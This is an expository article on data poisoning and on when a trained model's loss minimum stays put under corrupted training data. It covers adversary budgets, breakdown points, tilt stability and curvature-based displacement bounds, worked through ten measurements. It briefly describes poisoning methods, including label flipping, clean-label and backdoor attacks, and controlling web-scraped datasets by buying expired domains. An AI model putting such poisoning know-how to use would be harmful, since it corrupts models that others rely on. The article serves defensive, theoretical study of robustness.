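# Minima that stay in place when an adversary corrupts the training data

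## What happens to a trained model when its data has been tampered with?

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training searches for the parameter values that best fit a set of examples. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting those examples so that training yields a different model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers on poisoning, gives some cases from outside the laboratory. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from its conversations with users. A group of extremists submitted mislabelled pictures to skew Google's image search.

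Altering the training examples usually shifts the best-fitting parameters. How far they shift depends on the measure of fit and on what the adversary is allowed to change. Both factors matter even in averaging ten numbers.

### Training as a search for a minimum

Write D for the clean training data, a list of n points z₁, …, zₙ, and θ for the parameters, a list of d numbers. A loss function ℓ(θ, z) gives a score for how badly the model with parameters θ does on the point z. The training loss is the average of these scores,

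L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ),

and the minimiser θ*(D) is the parameter setting at which that average is lowest. Regression, classification and the fitting of probability distributions all take this form, as Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2019), in *Robust Risk Minimization for Statistical Learning*, set out. In regression, where the model predicts a number, the standard loss is the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome.

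The simplest case has a single parameter and no inputs. Take ten measurements of one quantity:

4.1, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, 4.9, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.6, 5.9

and look for the one number θ that represents them best. With squared error, ℓ = (θ − z)², the slope of the training loss at θ works out to 2(θ − mean). It is zero at the mean and nowhere else, so the mean, 5.0, is the minimiser. With absolute error, ℓ = |θ − z|, each point below θ contributes +1/n to the slope and each point above contributes −1/n, however far away it lies. The slope vanishes when equally many points lie on either side, which is the definition of the median. (With ten points, anything between 4.9 and 5.1 does equally well; by convention the median is the halfway value, again 5.0.)

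When a model has many parameters, the slope becomes the gradient, a list of d slopes, one for each parameter. Most training algorithms repeatedly take a small step downhill, against the gradient, until the gradient is close to zero. The Hessian, H, is the d × d matrix of second derivatives and measures how fast the gradient changes. The curvature of the loss along a direction v of length one is vᵀHv, which is large in a steep-sided valley and near zero on a flat floor. Where the gradient is zero and the curvature is positive in every direction, the loss has a local minimum, so no nearby setting does better. At a global minimum, no setting anywhere does better. For the ten numbers under squared error, H is the single number 2 at every θ, so the loss is bowl-shaped and its one local minimum is also the global one. The loss of a neural network has many minima, and training can end in any of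 a large number of them.

Statisticians call an estimate that minimises a sum of per-point losses an M-estimator. Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, use a closely related definition, in which the estimate solves Σ ψ(zᵢ, θ) = 0. Here ψ is usually the derivative of the per-point loss, so it measures how strongly each point pulls on the estimate. For the mean, this pull grows without limit in proportion to the point's distance from the estimate, while for the median it is always +1 or −1. Because the mean is also an M-estimator, an M-estimator need not be robust.

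### What the adversary may change

Lai and Bayraktar point out that no estimate is meaningful if an adversary can rewrite every record at will. Every analysis therefore begins by fixing a budget, which limits how much the adversary can change the data. If D is the original data and D' is the corrupted data, the displacement is the distance between the minima θ*(D) and θ*(D'). A minimum counts as stable if the largest displacement possible within the budget stays below a stated bound.

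Under a small-change budget, the adversary may alter every point, provided that the average size of the changes is at most η. Lai and Bayraktar write this as (1/n) Σ |Δᵢ|ᵖ ≤ ηᵖ, where Δᵢ is the change to point i. When p = 1, the left side is the average size of the changes. A larger p gives one big change more weight relative to many small ones. As p falls towards zero, the sum approaches the number of points changed. Lai and Bayraktar have in mind an attacker who has access to a whole database and keeps the total distortion low enough to escape notice.

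Under a fraction budget, the adversary may replace a fraction ε of the points with anything but must leave the rest unchanged. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call this strong contamination and let the adversary inspect the sample before choosing which points to replace. Some weaker adversaries may only add points, and others may only drop a fraction α of the sample.

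In classification, each data point has an input and a label, such as a picture and the word "dog", and an adversary may have access to only one of them. Label-flipping attacks change the labels but not the inputs. Clean-label attacks change the inputs slightly and keep the labels correct. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, describes clean-label attacks as stealthier, because an inspection that would expose a flipped label would not reveal them.

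All these budgets fit a definition from *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024), which assigns a weight to changing a point x into a point y and requires that the average weight over the n points be at most 1. If every change has weight 1/ε, the adversary can alter a fraction ε of the points. If changing a label has weight 1/ε and changing an input has infinite weight, the adversary can only flip labels. If everything except deletion has infinite weight, the adversary can only drop points. A weight of |x − y|/η gives the small-change budget with p = 1.

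For realistic values of ε, Osama and colleagues cite a standard textbook's estimate that outliers make up 1–10% of routine datasets with no adversary involved. An attacker's share may be much smaller. *SAGE* cites a finding by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that anyone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of images indexed from the web, by buying expired web domains. The attacker would choose all of the images in that share, about 40,000 in LAION-400M, though it is only a hundredth of the low estimate for ordinary outliers.

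### Ten numbers under attack

The table applies several of these changes to the ten measurements.

| Change to the data | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 added to every value | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 4.1 replaced with 100 | 14.59 | 5.15 |
| 4.1 replaced with 1,000,000 | 100,004.59 | 5.15 |
| 100 inserted as an eleventh value | 13.64 | 5.1 |
| 5.9 dropped | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Replacing a value z with X moves the mean by (X − z)/n, which has no limit because X has none. Any single replacement moves the median by at most 0.15, because it can shift the middle of the ranking by only one place. Four replacements cannot push the median above 5.75, but five, which is half the data, can move it to any value. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can move it arbitrarily far. Here it is one tenth for the mean and one half for the median. According to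 *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025), a paper on robust Bayesian inference, one half is also the highest possible breakdown point for any estimate that shifts by the same amount as the data when every value shifts equally.

Because both estimates move in step with the data, neither can resist the uniform shift. Ten thermometer readings that are all 0.1 degrees too high look exactly like accurate readings from a slightly warmer day. The training loss doesn't reveal the shift either, since its minimum under squared error is 0.276 both before and after. The shift moves the solution without changing the lowest attainable loss, two quantities that *Statistical Robustness of Empirical Risks in Machine Learning* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2020) keeps separate when comparing training on clean and contaminated data.

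The median can be more vulnerable than the mean when the adversary can distribute its changes unevenly. Suppose the average change is still 0.1, so the changes total 1.0. Raising 4.9, 5.1 and 5.2 to 5.4 takes exactly that much, since 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0. The mean rises to 5.1, as it would if the same total increase were divided among the points in any other way. The median rises to 5.4, four times as far. Because the median depends only on the few points in the middle, small changes concentrated there can move it a lot, whereas one extreme value moves it little. An estimate that resists one budget well can therefore do badly under the other.

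Models with more parameters show the same weakness as the mean. Osama and colleagues fitted a straight line by least squares (minimising squared error) to data with a cluster of corrupted points. Once the cluster is far enough out, a wrong line has a lower average loss than the right one, so ordinary training picks it. They also trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a line, on 100 points, about 5% of them from a tight cluster with a single label. The separating line shifted towards the cluster. In a third experiment, with 40 points, ten parameters and 20% of the outcomes drawn from a distribution with very heavy tails, two methods designed to withstand outliers cut the error of ordinary least squares by almost half. The corruption in these experiments was random or placed by hand, not optimised by an attacker, so the results show how ordinary training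 degrades but not how bad the worst case could be.

### When the adversary acts, and with what knowledge

A poisoning attack happens during training and changes the model's parameters, so it can affect inputs that nobody has altered. Much of the research on adversaries in machine learning instead concerns evasion attacks, in which someone alters the inputs to a finished model, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a vision system misreads it. These attacks leave the parameters unchanged and affect only the altered inputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also distinguishes between attacks during training and attacks during deployment in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In a backdoor attack, which involves both stages, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later presents inputs that contain it.

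Some attackers aim to lower overall accuracy, while others want the model to misclassify one particular input. If the parameters have barely moved, and predictions depend smoothly on them, neither kind of attacker can have achieved much. A bound on how far the parameters move therefore protects against many goals at once, though it also rules out some movements that would have done no harm.

Worst-case analyses usually assume a white-box adversary, which NIST defines as one with full knowledge of the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters (the settings the developer fixes before training). *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also gives the adversary the parameter values at every training step, so the attack can adapt during training. A black-box adversary knows little or nothing of this, and grey-box adversaries fall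 in between. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but a guarantee that holds against full knowledge also holds against less. Keeping these details secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, design the poison against it, and then use that poison on the real model. Cinà and colleagues report that most black-box poisoning attacks work this way.

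To move the median from 5.0 to 5.4, the adversary had to know which three values to raise. Blanc and Valiant compare adversaries who see the sample with adversaries who must corrupt the underlying distribution before the sample is drawn. They prove that any algorithm that withstands the second kind can be made to withstand the first, up to a small chosen error, by running it on a random subsample of a larger dataset. In their bound, the size of the larger dataset grows as the fourth power of the original sample size. Some increase is unavoidable. For example, when the task is to estimate how many equally likely outcomes a distribution has and the adversary can delete points, the required sample grows from roughly the square root of the number of possible outcomes to roughly that number itself if the adversary can see the sample. The theorem is of little help to someone who has a fixed dataset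 and can't collect more.

### From outliers to poisoning

Statisticians were the first to study this problem, with faulty measurements in mind. *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences* (2023) traces the word "robust" to George Box in 1953 and counts John Tukey, Peter Huber and Frank Hampel among the pioneers who followed. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), Huber studied normal distributions with some contamination mixed in and found estimators between the mean and the median that were, in a precise sense, the most robust. The loss function now named after Huber is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of any single point. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, called Huber's article the founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures". Hampel contributed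 the breakdown point and the influence function in work from 1968 and 1971. The influence function is the rate at which an estimate changes as one adds a point with a tiny weight.

Learning theorists began studying malicious corruption of training data in the 1980s. In Leslie Valiant's 1985 model, examples arrive one at a time, and each has a fixed probability of being supplied by an adversary who has seen all the earlier ones. Michael Kearns and Ming Li developed the idea further in 1988, in work that NIST classifies as evasion but the theory literature treats as a study of corrupted training examples. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proved that Valiant's model, Huber's contamination and the form of data poisoning in which an attacker inspects the sample and adds points to it are equivalent, in the sense that a larger sample compensates for the differences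 between them.

Security researchers built the first known poisoning attacks in 2006, against software that generates signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. These relied on tricks specific to each system. In 2012, researchers began to use a general formulation that treats poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another. The attacker searches for the data that will do the most damage once the victim minimises the training loss on them. Battista Biggio and colleagues used this approach against support vector machines, a widely used type of classifier, by following the gradient of the model's error with respect to the poisoned points. Cinà and colleagues divide later attacks on overall accuracy into those that change a few training points a great deal and those that change all of them slightly.

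## How can one state formally that a minimum must stay put?

Each row of the table of ten measurements showed a single attack. A formal requirement has to cover every corruption that the budget permits, including those nobody has thought of. The quantity to limit is the worst-case displacement,

W = sup ‖θ*(D′) − θ*(D)‖, over all D′ within the budget of D.

The bars denote the distance between two parameter settings, and the supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no displacement exceeds. Lai and Bayraktar define the same quantity from the side of the attacker, who chooses the changes Δ₁, …, Δₙ to move the estimate as far as possible within the limit η.

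For the ten measurements and an average change of at most η = 0.1, W is 0.1 for the mean, because the average of the changes cannot exceed the average of their sizes. W is 0.4 for the median, because no way of distributing the same total change moves the median further than the earlier attack on three middle values.

### Three bounds on the displacement

The simplest requirement is that W stay below a tolerance r for one fixed budget. With r = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the mean and the median both pass. If the adversary may instead replace one of the ten points with any value, the median still passes, with W = 0.15, but the mean fails because its W is infinite. This requirement does not limit W at other budgets, so a minimum that moves by 0.4 at η = 0.1 could move by 40 at η = 0.11.

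Lipschitz stability requires that W(η) ≤ κη for some constant κ and every budget η up to some limit, so halving the budget halves the bound. For the mean, κ is 1. For the median of ten points it is 5, because the adversary can apply the whole total of 10η to one of the two middle values, and the median, which lies halfway between them, moves half as far. With a thousand points κ would be 500, although the median moves at that rate only until the altered value reaches its neighbour in the ranking.

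A requirement on the breakdown point concerns only whether W is finite. For example, requiring a breakdown point of at least 0.2 ensures that W stays finite whenever the adversary replaces less than a fifth of the data.

If an estimate shifts by the same amount as the data, it cannot be guaranteed to stay within any fixed distance of its original value once an adversary corrupts half the points. Oja (2005) shows why in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*. Given an even number of points, the adversary can either add c to every point in the first half or subtract c from every point in the second half. Each corrupted dataset differs from the original in half its points, and the first is the second shifted up by c. The two estimates therefore differ by c, so at least one of them lies c/2 or more from the original estimate. The adversary can make this displacement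 arbitrarily large by increasing c.

Below the breakdown point, the displacement is finite but can be large. Six zeros and four hundreds have a median of 0. Changing two of the zeros to 100 raises the median to 100, yet the sample's breakdown point is still one half. In *Breakdown and groups*, Davies and Gather (2005) defend a definition that counts only infinite displacement. They compare it to a derivative, which is also a limit and is useful because it reflects what happens at small finite sizes. In the *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, they describe a game in which a player alters a sample point by point. The median stays near zero for nine moves and jumps to about 100 on the tenth.

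### Continuity and tilting

Hampel's qualitative robustness, from 1971, requires continuity but no particular rate. Suppose the clean data are n independent draws from a distribution P and the corrupted data are n independent draws from Q. In the version that Guo and colleagues use, for every tolerance t there must be a δ and a minimum sample size N such that, whenever Q is within δ of P and n ≥ N, the estimate's distribution under Q is within t of its distribution under P.

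The usual measure of distance between two distributions P and Q is the Prokhorov metric. Q is within δ of P if one can turn P into Q by moving at most a fraction δ of the probability any distance and the rest no further than δ. The metric thus combines the small-change budget with the fraction budget. *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines* (2009) describes a qualitatively robust estimator as one that tolerates small errors in many observations and large errors in a few.

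The mean fails this test. Moving 1% of the distribution to 10,000 leaves Q within 0.01 of P but raises the mean by about 100, and moving a smaller share much further raises it even more. Trimmed means, which discard the extreme values before averaging, pass, according to *A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples* (2014). Guo and colleagues add a term to the distance that measures how much the tails of P and Q differ, so an adversary can no longer move a small share of the data arbitrarily far while keeping Q close to P. This lets them prove that the lowest attainable loss is robust even for squared error, though the result does not cover the minimiser.

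Qualitative robustness has two drawbacks as a security requirement. No formula links δ to t, so a designer cannot calculate how much corruption is tolerable. The adversary also corrupts the distribution before anyone draws the sample, so the definition does not cover an attacker who inspects the data first, unless a result like Blanc and Valiant's extends the guarantee to that case.

Optimisation theorists have their own requirement, called tilt stability. Poliquin and Rockafellar defined it, and Drusvyatskiy and Lewis (2012) restate the definition in *Tilt stability, uniform quadratic growth, and strong metric regularity of the subdifferential*. Subtracting a small linear term ⟨v, θ⟩ from the loss L(θ) tips the whole surface slightly in the direction v. A local minimum is tilt-stable if, within some ball around it, the tilted loss L(θ) − ⟨v, θ⟩ has exactly one minimiser for every small v,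 and that minimiser moves by at most a constant times the change in v.

*Introduction to Nonsmooth Analysis and Optimization* (2020) points out that changing the outcomes in least squares is exactly a tilt of the loss. With the ten measurements, replacing each zᵢ by zᵢ + Δᵢ changes the loss by −2θ times the average of the Δᵢ, plus a constant that does not involve θ. So v is twice the average change. Since the curvature is 2, the minimum moves by v/2, which is the average change.

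Other corruptions change a smooth loss in more complicated ways, but the same bound can still apply. The original loss has gradient v at the corrupted minimum θ′, so tilting that loss by v makes its gradient zero at θ′. If θ′ lies inside the ball and v is small enough, tilt stability limits the displacement to a constant times the size of v.

Drusvyatskiy and Lewis prove that, for a very broad class of functions, tilt stability is equivalent to a growth condition: for some c > 0, every slightly tilted loss rises above its own minimum by at least c times the squared distance from it. One half of the proof is short. If θᵥ and θ_w are the minimisers under tilts v and w, the growth condition gives

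L(θ_w) ≥ L(θᵥ) + ⟨v, θ_w − θᵥ⟩ + c‖θ_w − θᵥ‖²,

and the same inequality with v and w exchanged. Adding the two cancels the losses and leaves ⟨v − w, θᵥ − θ_w⟩ ≥ 2c‖θᵥ − θ_w‖², from which ‖θᵥ − θ_w‖ ≤ ‖v − w‖/(2c). For the ten measurements c is 1, and the minimum moves by exactly half the tilt.

The condition must hold for the tilted losses as well as the original. Drusvyatskiy and Lewis give the example (|x| + |y|)², which grows quadratically in every direction from its minimum at the origin. Adding t(x + y) with t = 0.1 makes every point on the segment from (−0.05, 0) to (0, −0.05) a minimiser. *Characterizations of Tilt-Stable Local Minimizers of a Class of Matrix Optimization Problems* (2025) gives this fragility of ordinary strong minima as a computational reason to want tilt-stable ones.

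For a twice-differentiable loss, a point with zero gradient is a tilt-stable minimum exactly when the curvature is positive in every direction. Royset (2024), in *Variational Analysis of a Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Optimization Problem*, shows what goes wrong without curvature, using a function that is zero for negative x and x⁴ for positive x. A tilt of y > 0 puts the minimum at (y/4)^(1/3). A tilt of 0.004 moves it to 0.1, which is 25 times the tilt, and a tilt of 0.000004 moves it to 0.01, which is 2,500 times the tilt, so no constant bounds the ratio of movement to tilt for all small tilts. If y is negative, there is no minimum.

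A corner can be better than curvature at keeping a minimum in place under tilts. Royset's function max{−x, 2x} has a corner at zero, and its minimum stays there until the tilt exceeds 1 in one direction or 2 in the other. Absolute error also has corners, but they sit at the data points, which an adversary can move. If 5.0 is added to the ten measurements as an eleventh, the average absolute error has a corner at the median, 5.0. Any tilt smaller than 1/11 leaves the median in place, so it is tilt-stable with constant zero. Yet an adversary who raises 5.0 to 5.05 moves the median by 0.05, eleven times the average change per measurement. For losses with corners, tilt stability can therefore be a poor guide to stability under data corruption. Royset mentions a stronger notion, full stability, for perturbations other than tilts.

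Theorems about smooth losses directly cover changes to the data, within limits. *Data-driven discovery of sparse governing equations with parameterized operators* (2026) presents a method that selects a few terms of a differential equation from noisy measurements. It proves that if the Hessian at a local minimum is positive definite (has positive curvature in every direction), then every perturbation smaller than some δ leaves a strict local minimum nearby, with the same terms selected. The theorem guarantees only that such a δ exists, which is not enough to determine whether an adversary's stated budget is below it.

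### Distance when the minimiser is a set

All these definitions assume that θ*(D) is a single point, but every point in the interval from 4.9 to 5.1 minimises the absolute error on the ten measurements. If an adversary raises 5.1 to 5.2, the interval becomes 4.9 to 5.2, and the size of the displacement depends on how one measures it.

- The halfway value moves by 0.05.
- The old answer, 5.0, still minimises the loss, so the distance from it to the nearest new minimiser is 0.
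- The new minimiser furthest from the old interval is 5.2, at a distance of 0.1.
- A training run that ended at 4.9 before the attack and at 5.2 after it would have moved by 0.3.

*Introduction to Nonsmooth Analysis and Optimization* uses the second of these measures, the distance from one old solution to the nearest new one, in a Lipschitz condition called the Aubin property. This measure is enough if training reliably follows the old minimum, but the third is safer if training may end at any new minimiser. The Hausdorff distance is stricter still, since it also counts old minimisers that have no new one nearby. *On the Concentration of the Minimizers of Empirical Risks* (Escande, 2023) also bounds a distance between two sets of minimisers, those of a random sample and those of the underlying distribution.

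Measuring movement by the largest gap between any old and any new minimiser mixes the adversary's effect with the arbitrariness of which minimiser training happens to reach. For the ten measurements, this gap is 0.2 even before anyone has changed the data. The problem is serious for neural networks, whose losses have many minima.

### Staying put without being useful

An estimator that returns zero for any data has W = 0 under every budget. It fully satisfies each requirement above, though Oja calls it "stupid". Training often includes a penalty λθ², which favours small parameters and leads to this same estimator as λ grows without bound. For the ten measurements, the minimiser of the squared error plus this penalty is 5/(1 + λ), and with η = 0.1 its worst-case displacement is 0.1/(1 + λ).

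| λ | Estimate | W at η = 0.1 | Average squared error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.276 |
| 1/49 | 4.9 | 0.098 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 6.526 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 20.526 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0 | 25.276 |

A larger penalty always makes the estimate more stable, but by λ = 9 the estimate is worthless. A stability requirement therefore also needs an accuracy condition, such as a cap on the clean loss. If the average squared error is capped at 0.286, the penalty can reduce W only from 0.1 to 0.098.

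A rule that ignores the data can still satisfy a cap that applies to a single dataset. For example, "always answer 5.0" attains the lowest possible loss on these ten measurements and never moves. The accuracy condition therefore has to hold for every plausible clean dataset, and stability and accuracy then conflict. If the ten measurements and the same measurements plus 0.1 are both plausible, a rule that stays within *a* of the mean on both must move by at least 0.1 − 2*a* between them.

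Statisticians usually state the accuracy condition in terms of distributions. An estimator is Fisher consistent if it returns the true parameter when applied to the true distribution, whatever that parameter is. An estimator that always returns 5.0 is not Fisher consistent, because it is right only when the true value is 5.0. For the M-estimators that Lai and Bayraktar study, Fisher consistency means that the average pull, E[ψ(X, θ)], is zero when X comes from the distribution with parameter θ.

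Requiring Fisher consistency does not fix the problem with the breakdown point, however. Davies and Gather discuss an example that a referee proposed as a case where no sensible estimator could have a breakdown point above one third. The task is to estimate the slope of a line through the origin from 2m points at x = 0, which carry no information about the slope, and m points at x = 1. They compute the least-squares slope and clip it to the range from −n to n. As n grows, the clipping stops affecting the estimate, so the estimate converges to the true slope. But no corruption can push it to infinity, and its breakdown point is therefore 1.

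Clipping the mean of the ten measurements in the same way gives 10 when a single value becomes 1,000,000. This is finite but twice the correct answer of 5. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (He, 2005) offers a similar construction as a warning to follow the spirit of the definition rather than its letter. A finite tolerance r removes the incentive to clip this way, because a displacement of 5 exceeds any sensible r.

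Another repair is to admit only equivariant estimators, whose estimates shift or rescale along with the data. This excludes constant estimators when the task is to locate the centre of some data, but not in logistic regression, where the natural symmetries (exchanging the two labels, rescaling the inputs) leave a parameter vector of zero unchanged, so the always-zero estimator qualifies. Oja lists definitions under which an estimator also breaks down when its estimate reaches the edge of its possible range or no longer depends on the clean data. Clipping is sometimes justified, though. Davies and Gather note that someone who really knows the range of possible values can legitimately use it to obtain a breakdown point of 1.

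With an accuracy condition in place, the requirement can take the form of a constrained problem. Keep the loss fixed and search among its local minima:

minimise L(θ) over the local minima θ of L, subject to W(θ) ≤ r,

where W(θ) is the largest distance that this particular minimum can travel within the budget. A bowl-shaped loss has only one candidate, which either meets the constraint or does not. The search has real content only when there are several minima to choose from.

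Alternatively, one can choose among estimators, which amounts to choosing the loss itself:

minimise W(T) over the estimators T in some class, subject to an accuracy condition.

Lai and Bayraktar take this second approach, minimising the rate at which W grows as η rises from zero, subject to Fisher consistency and a cap on the effect of a single outlier. For estimating a location, the mean is optimal without the cap, but the best estimator under the cap limits the influence of points in the tails. Because the growth rate depends on the dataset, they use its limit as the sample size increases, which depends only on the underlying distribution.

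### Requirements that resemble this one

Minimax training chooses the θ whose loss is lowest on the worst dataset within the budget. This controls the loss at a fixed θ, whereas W concerns where the minimum goes. Take ten data points with input 0.01 and outcome 0, and a model that predicts θ times the input. The least-squares answer is θ = 0. If the adversary may change the outcomes by up to 0.1 (as a root mean square), the worst-case loss at θ = 0 is only 0.01, yet adding 0.1 to every outcome moves the minimiser to θ = 10. A minimum can also stay almost in place while the loss becomes very large. Replacing 4.1 with 1,000,000 in the ten measurements moves the median by only 0.15, but raises the average absolute error to about 100,000. Under a fraction budget the worst-case loss is infinite for every θ, so minimax training cannot be used to choose between them.

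Even under a budget where both requirements make sense, the two adversaries change the data differently. Suppose the root mean square of the changes to the ten measurements can be at most 0.1. The change that most increases the squared error pushes each value away from the mean in proportion to its distance from it, raising the loss from 0.276 to 0.391. These changes average to zero, so the mean does not move. Adding 0.1 to every value moves the mean as far as the budget allows without raising its loss. For any θ, the worst-case loss is (√L(θ) + 0.1)², which is lowest where L(θ) is lowest. Minimax training therefore returns the ordinary mean and adds no stability.

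Some notions of robustness concern only how well training succeeds. One proposal, from an informal discussion of gradient descent among AI alignment researchers, measures an optimiser's capability by its average loss reduction per step over a long run. The capability is robust if it stays about the same when someone perturbs the training setup, for example by changing the dataset or the starting parameters. An optimiser would still count as robust by this definition if an attack led training to a different minimum with the same loss. The definition also includes no perturbation budget or worst case, so it can be used to compare two training runs but not to identify which perturbations are dangerous.

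Another idea related to W concerns changes to the solution after training. *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues, 2018) studies how to find the maximum of an unknown function from a limited number of evaluations, knowing that an adversary may then shift the chosen point. Its algorithm, StableOpt, looks for a point whose neighbours also have high values. In terms of a loss, that favours broad, flat valleys, but flatness lets corrupted data move a minimum. Compare the losses 100θ² and 0.01θ². Shifting θ by 0.1 from the minimum raises the steep loss by 1 and the flat one by 0.0001, so the flat one is far better by StableOpt's standard. But a tilt of 1 moves the steep loss's minimum by 0.005 and the flat one's by 50.

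Learning theorists use "stability" in yet another sense. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, used it to bound the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. As Escande states their best-known version, a minimiser is uniformly stable if swapping one training point for another changes the loss on any point by no more than a small amount. With a penalty of strength λ, that amount is proportional to 1/(λn), according to the lecture notes *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability*, so it shrinks as the dataset grows. But an adversary who can corrupt a fraction ε of the data can make εn swaps, and the resulting bound is proportional to ε/λ, which does not shrink as n grows.

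With a thousand readings near 0 on a scale that runs to 10, swapping one reading moves the mean by at most 0.01 and changes the squared error on any reading by at most 0.2, when that error can be as large as 100. Replacing a tenth of the readings with 10 moves the mean by 1. The reverse failure occurs when the data have no upper limit. Under a small-change budget of 0.1, the mean of the ten measurements never moves by more than 0.1, but a single swap can move it any distance. Guo and colleagues also point out that the usual one-point results make a different assumption, that every training point, including the replacement, is an independent draw from the true distribution.

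Finally, a user may care only whether the model's predictions change. A classifier that outputs "yes" when θx is positive makes the same predictions at θ = 1 and θ = 100, despite the displacement of 99. But if a classifier outputs "yes" when x exceeds θ, moving θ from 5.0 to 5.1 changes its output for an input of 5.05 from "yes" to "no". How small r must be therefore depends on how close the relevant inputs are to the decision boundary.

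## What determines how far the minimum moves?

When the data change only slightly, how far the minimum moves depends on how much the change alters the gradient at the old minimum and on how sharply the loss curves there.

### Following the minimum as the data change

Suppose the adversary shifts each point gradually, from zᵢ to zᵢ + tΔᵢ, with t starting at 0. Let g(θ, t) be the gradient of the training loss at θ when the shift has reached t, and let θ(t) be the minimiser at that stage. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

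g(θ(t), t) = 0 for every t.

As t grows, the left side changes for two reasons. The minimiser moves, which changes the gradient at the rate H · dθ/dt. The data also change, which alters the gradient at a fixed θ at some rate ġ. The two effects must cancel, so at t = 0

H · dθ/dt + ġ = 0, and therefore dθ/dt = −H⁻¹ġ.

To first order, the minimiser moves by minus the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, times the change in the gradient. The implicit function theorem guarantees that the path θ(t) exists for small t if H is invertible and the gradient varies smoothly with both θ and the data. Bayraktar and Lai (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, start from the same formula.

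For the ten measurements under squared error, H is 2. Adding 0.1 to every value changes the gradient at 5.0 from 0 to −0.2, so the minimiser moves by 0.2/2 = 0.1. The formula is exact here because the loss is quadratic and the attack does not change its curvature. From here on, the loss is half the squared error, (θ − z)²/2, which has the same minimiser and a curvature of 1.

With several parameters, the direction of the gradient change matters as much as its size. Take a straight line fitted to points of which half lie at x = −0.1 and half at x = 0.1. The curvature is 1 for the intercept and 0.01 (the average of x²) for the slope. Now compare two attacks, each of which changes every outcome by 0.1:

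- Raising every outcome changes the gradient by 0.1 in the intercept's direction. The intercept moves by 0.1 and the slope stays put.
- Raising the outcomes on the right and lowering those on the left changes the gradient by only 0.01, in the slope's direction. The slope moves by 0.01/0.01 = 1.

The second attack changes the gradient a tenth as much but moves the minimum ten times as far. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) likewise states that adding or removing a single data point changes the estimate most when the point's gradient lines up with a flat direction of the loss.

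In least squares, flatness increases the displacement a little less than the factor H⁻¹ suggests, because the inputs that make a direction flat also reduce the outcomes' effect on the gradient in that direction. If the root mean square of the changes to the outcomes is at most η, the minimum can move at most η divided by the square root of the smallest curvature. For the line this is 0.1/√0.01 = 1, so the second attack was the worst possible.

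### A bound from curvature, and what curvature costs

A strongly convex loss has curvature of at least some μ > 0 in every direction and at every θ. For such a loss one can bound the displacement without assuming that the change is small. Strong convexity implies that, for any two settings a and b,

⟨∇L(a) − ∇L(b), a − b⟩ ≥ μ‖a − b‖².

Let a be the corrupted minimiser θ′ and b the clean one, θ*. Since ∇L(θ*) = 0,

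μ‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ ⟨∇L(θ′), θ′ − θ*⟩ ≤ ‖∇L(θ′)‖ · ‖θ′ − θ*‖.

The corrupted loss has zero gradient at θ′, so ∇L(θ′) is, up to sign, the amount by which the corruption changed the gradient there. Dividing by the distance gives

displacement ≤ gradient change / smallest curvature.

*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) applies these steps to data that shift in response to the deployed model. The bound is exact for the attack on the slope. For the attack on the intercept, it gives 0.1/0.01 = 10 although the true displacement is 0.1, because it divides by the smallest curvature even if the gradient changed in a steep direction.

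Under a fraction budget, the bound is useful only if the gradient from any single point is limited. If each point's gradient has length at most G, replacing a fraction ε of the points changes the average gradient by at most 2Gε and moves the minimum by at most 2Gε/μ. Squared error fails this condition. Huber's loss satisfies it, with G equal to the threshold b where the loss turns from quadratic to linear, but its linear parts have no curvature, so μ has to come from something else.

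The usual way to increase curvature is a penalty λθ²/2, which adds λ in every direction. For the mean, this divides both the estimate and its worst-case displacement by 1 + λ. The displacement falls by λη/(1 + λ), and the estimate moves towards zero by λ|mean|/(1 + λ).

The ratio of the bias to the reduction in displacement is |mean|/η, whatever λ is. For the ten measurements with η = 0.1, this ratio is 50, so reducing the displacement by 0.001 adds 0.05 of bias. Under attack, the estimate can end up (λ|mean| + η)/(1 + λ) away from the clean mean, and this distance shrinks as λ grows only if |mean| < η. Similarly, a penalty on the distance from a prior guess reduces the worst-case error only if the guess is within η of the clean mean.

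The conflict is sharper with Huber's loss. With b = 0.5 and λ = 1, replacing one of the ten measurements can move the estimate by at most 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. But the gradient of the average loss is now at most 0.5 in size, while the gradient of the penalty is θ, so the estimate on clean data is 0.5 instead of 5. Lowering λ to 0.01 removes nearly all of that bias but raises the bound on the estimate's movement to 10.

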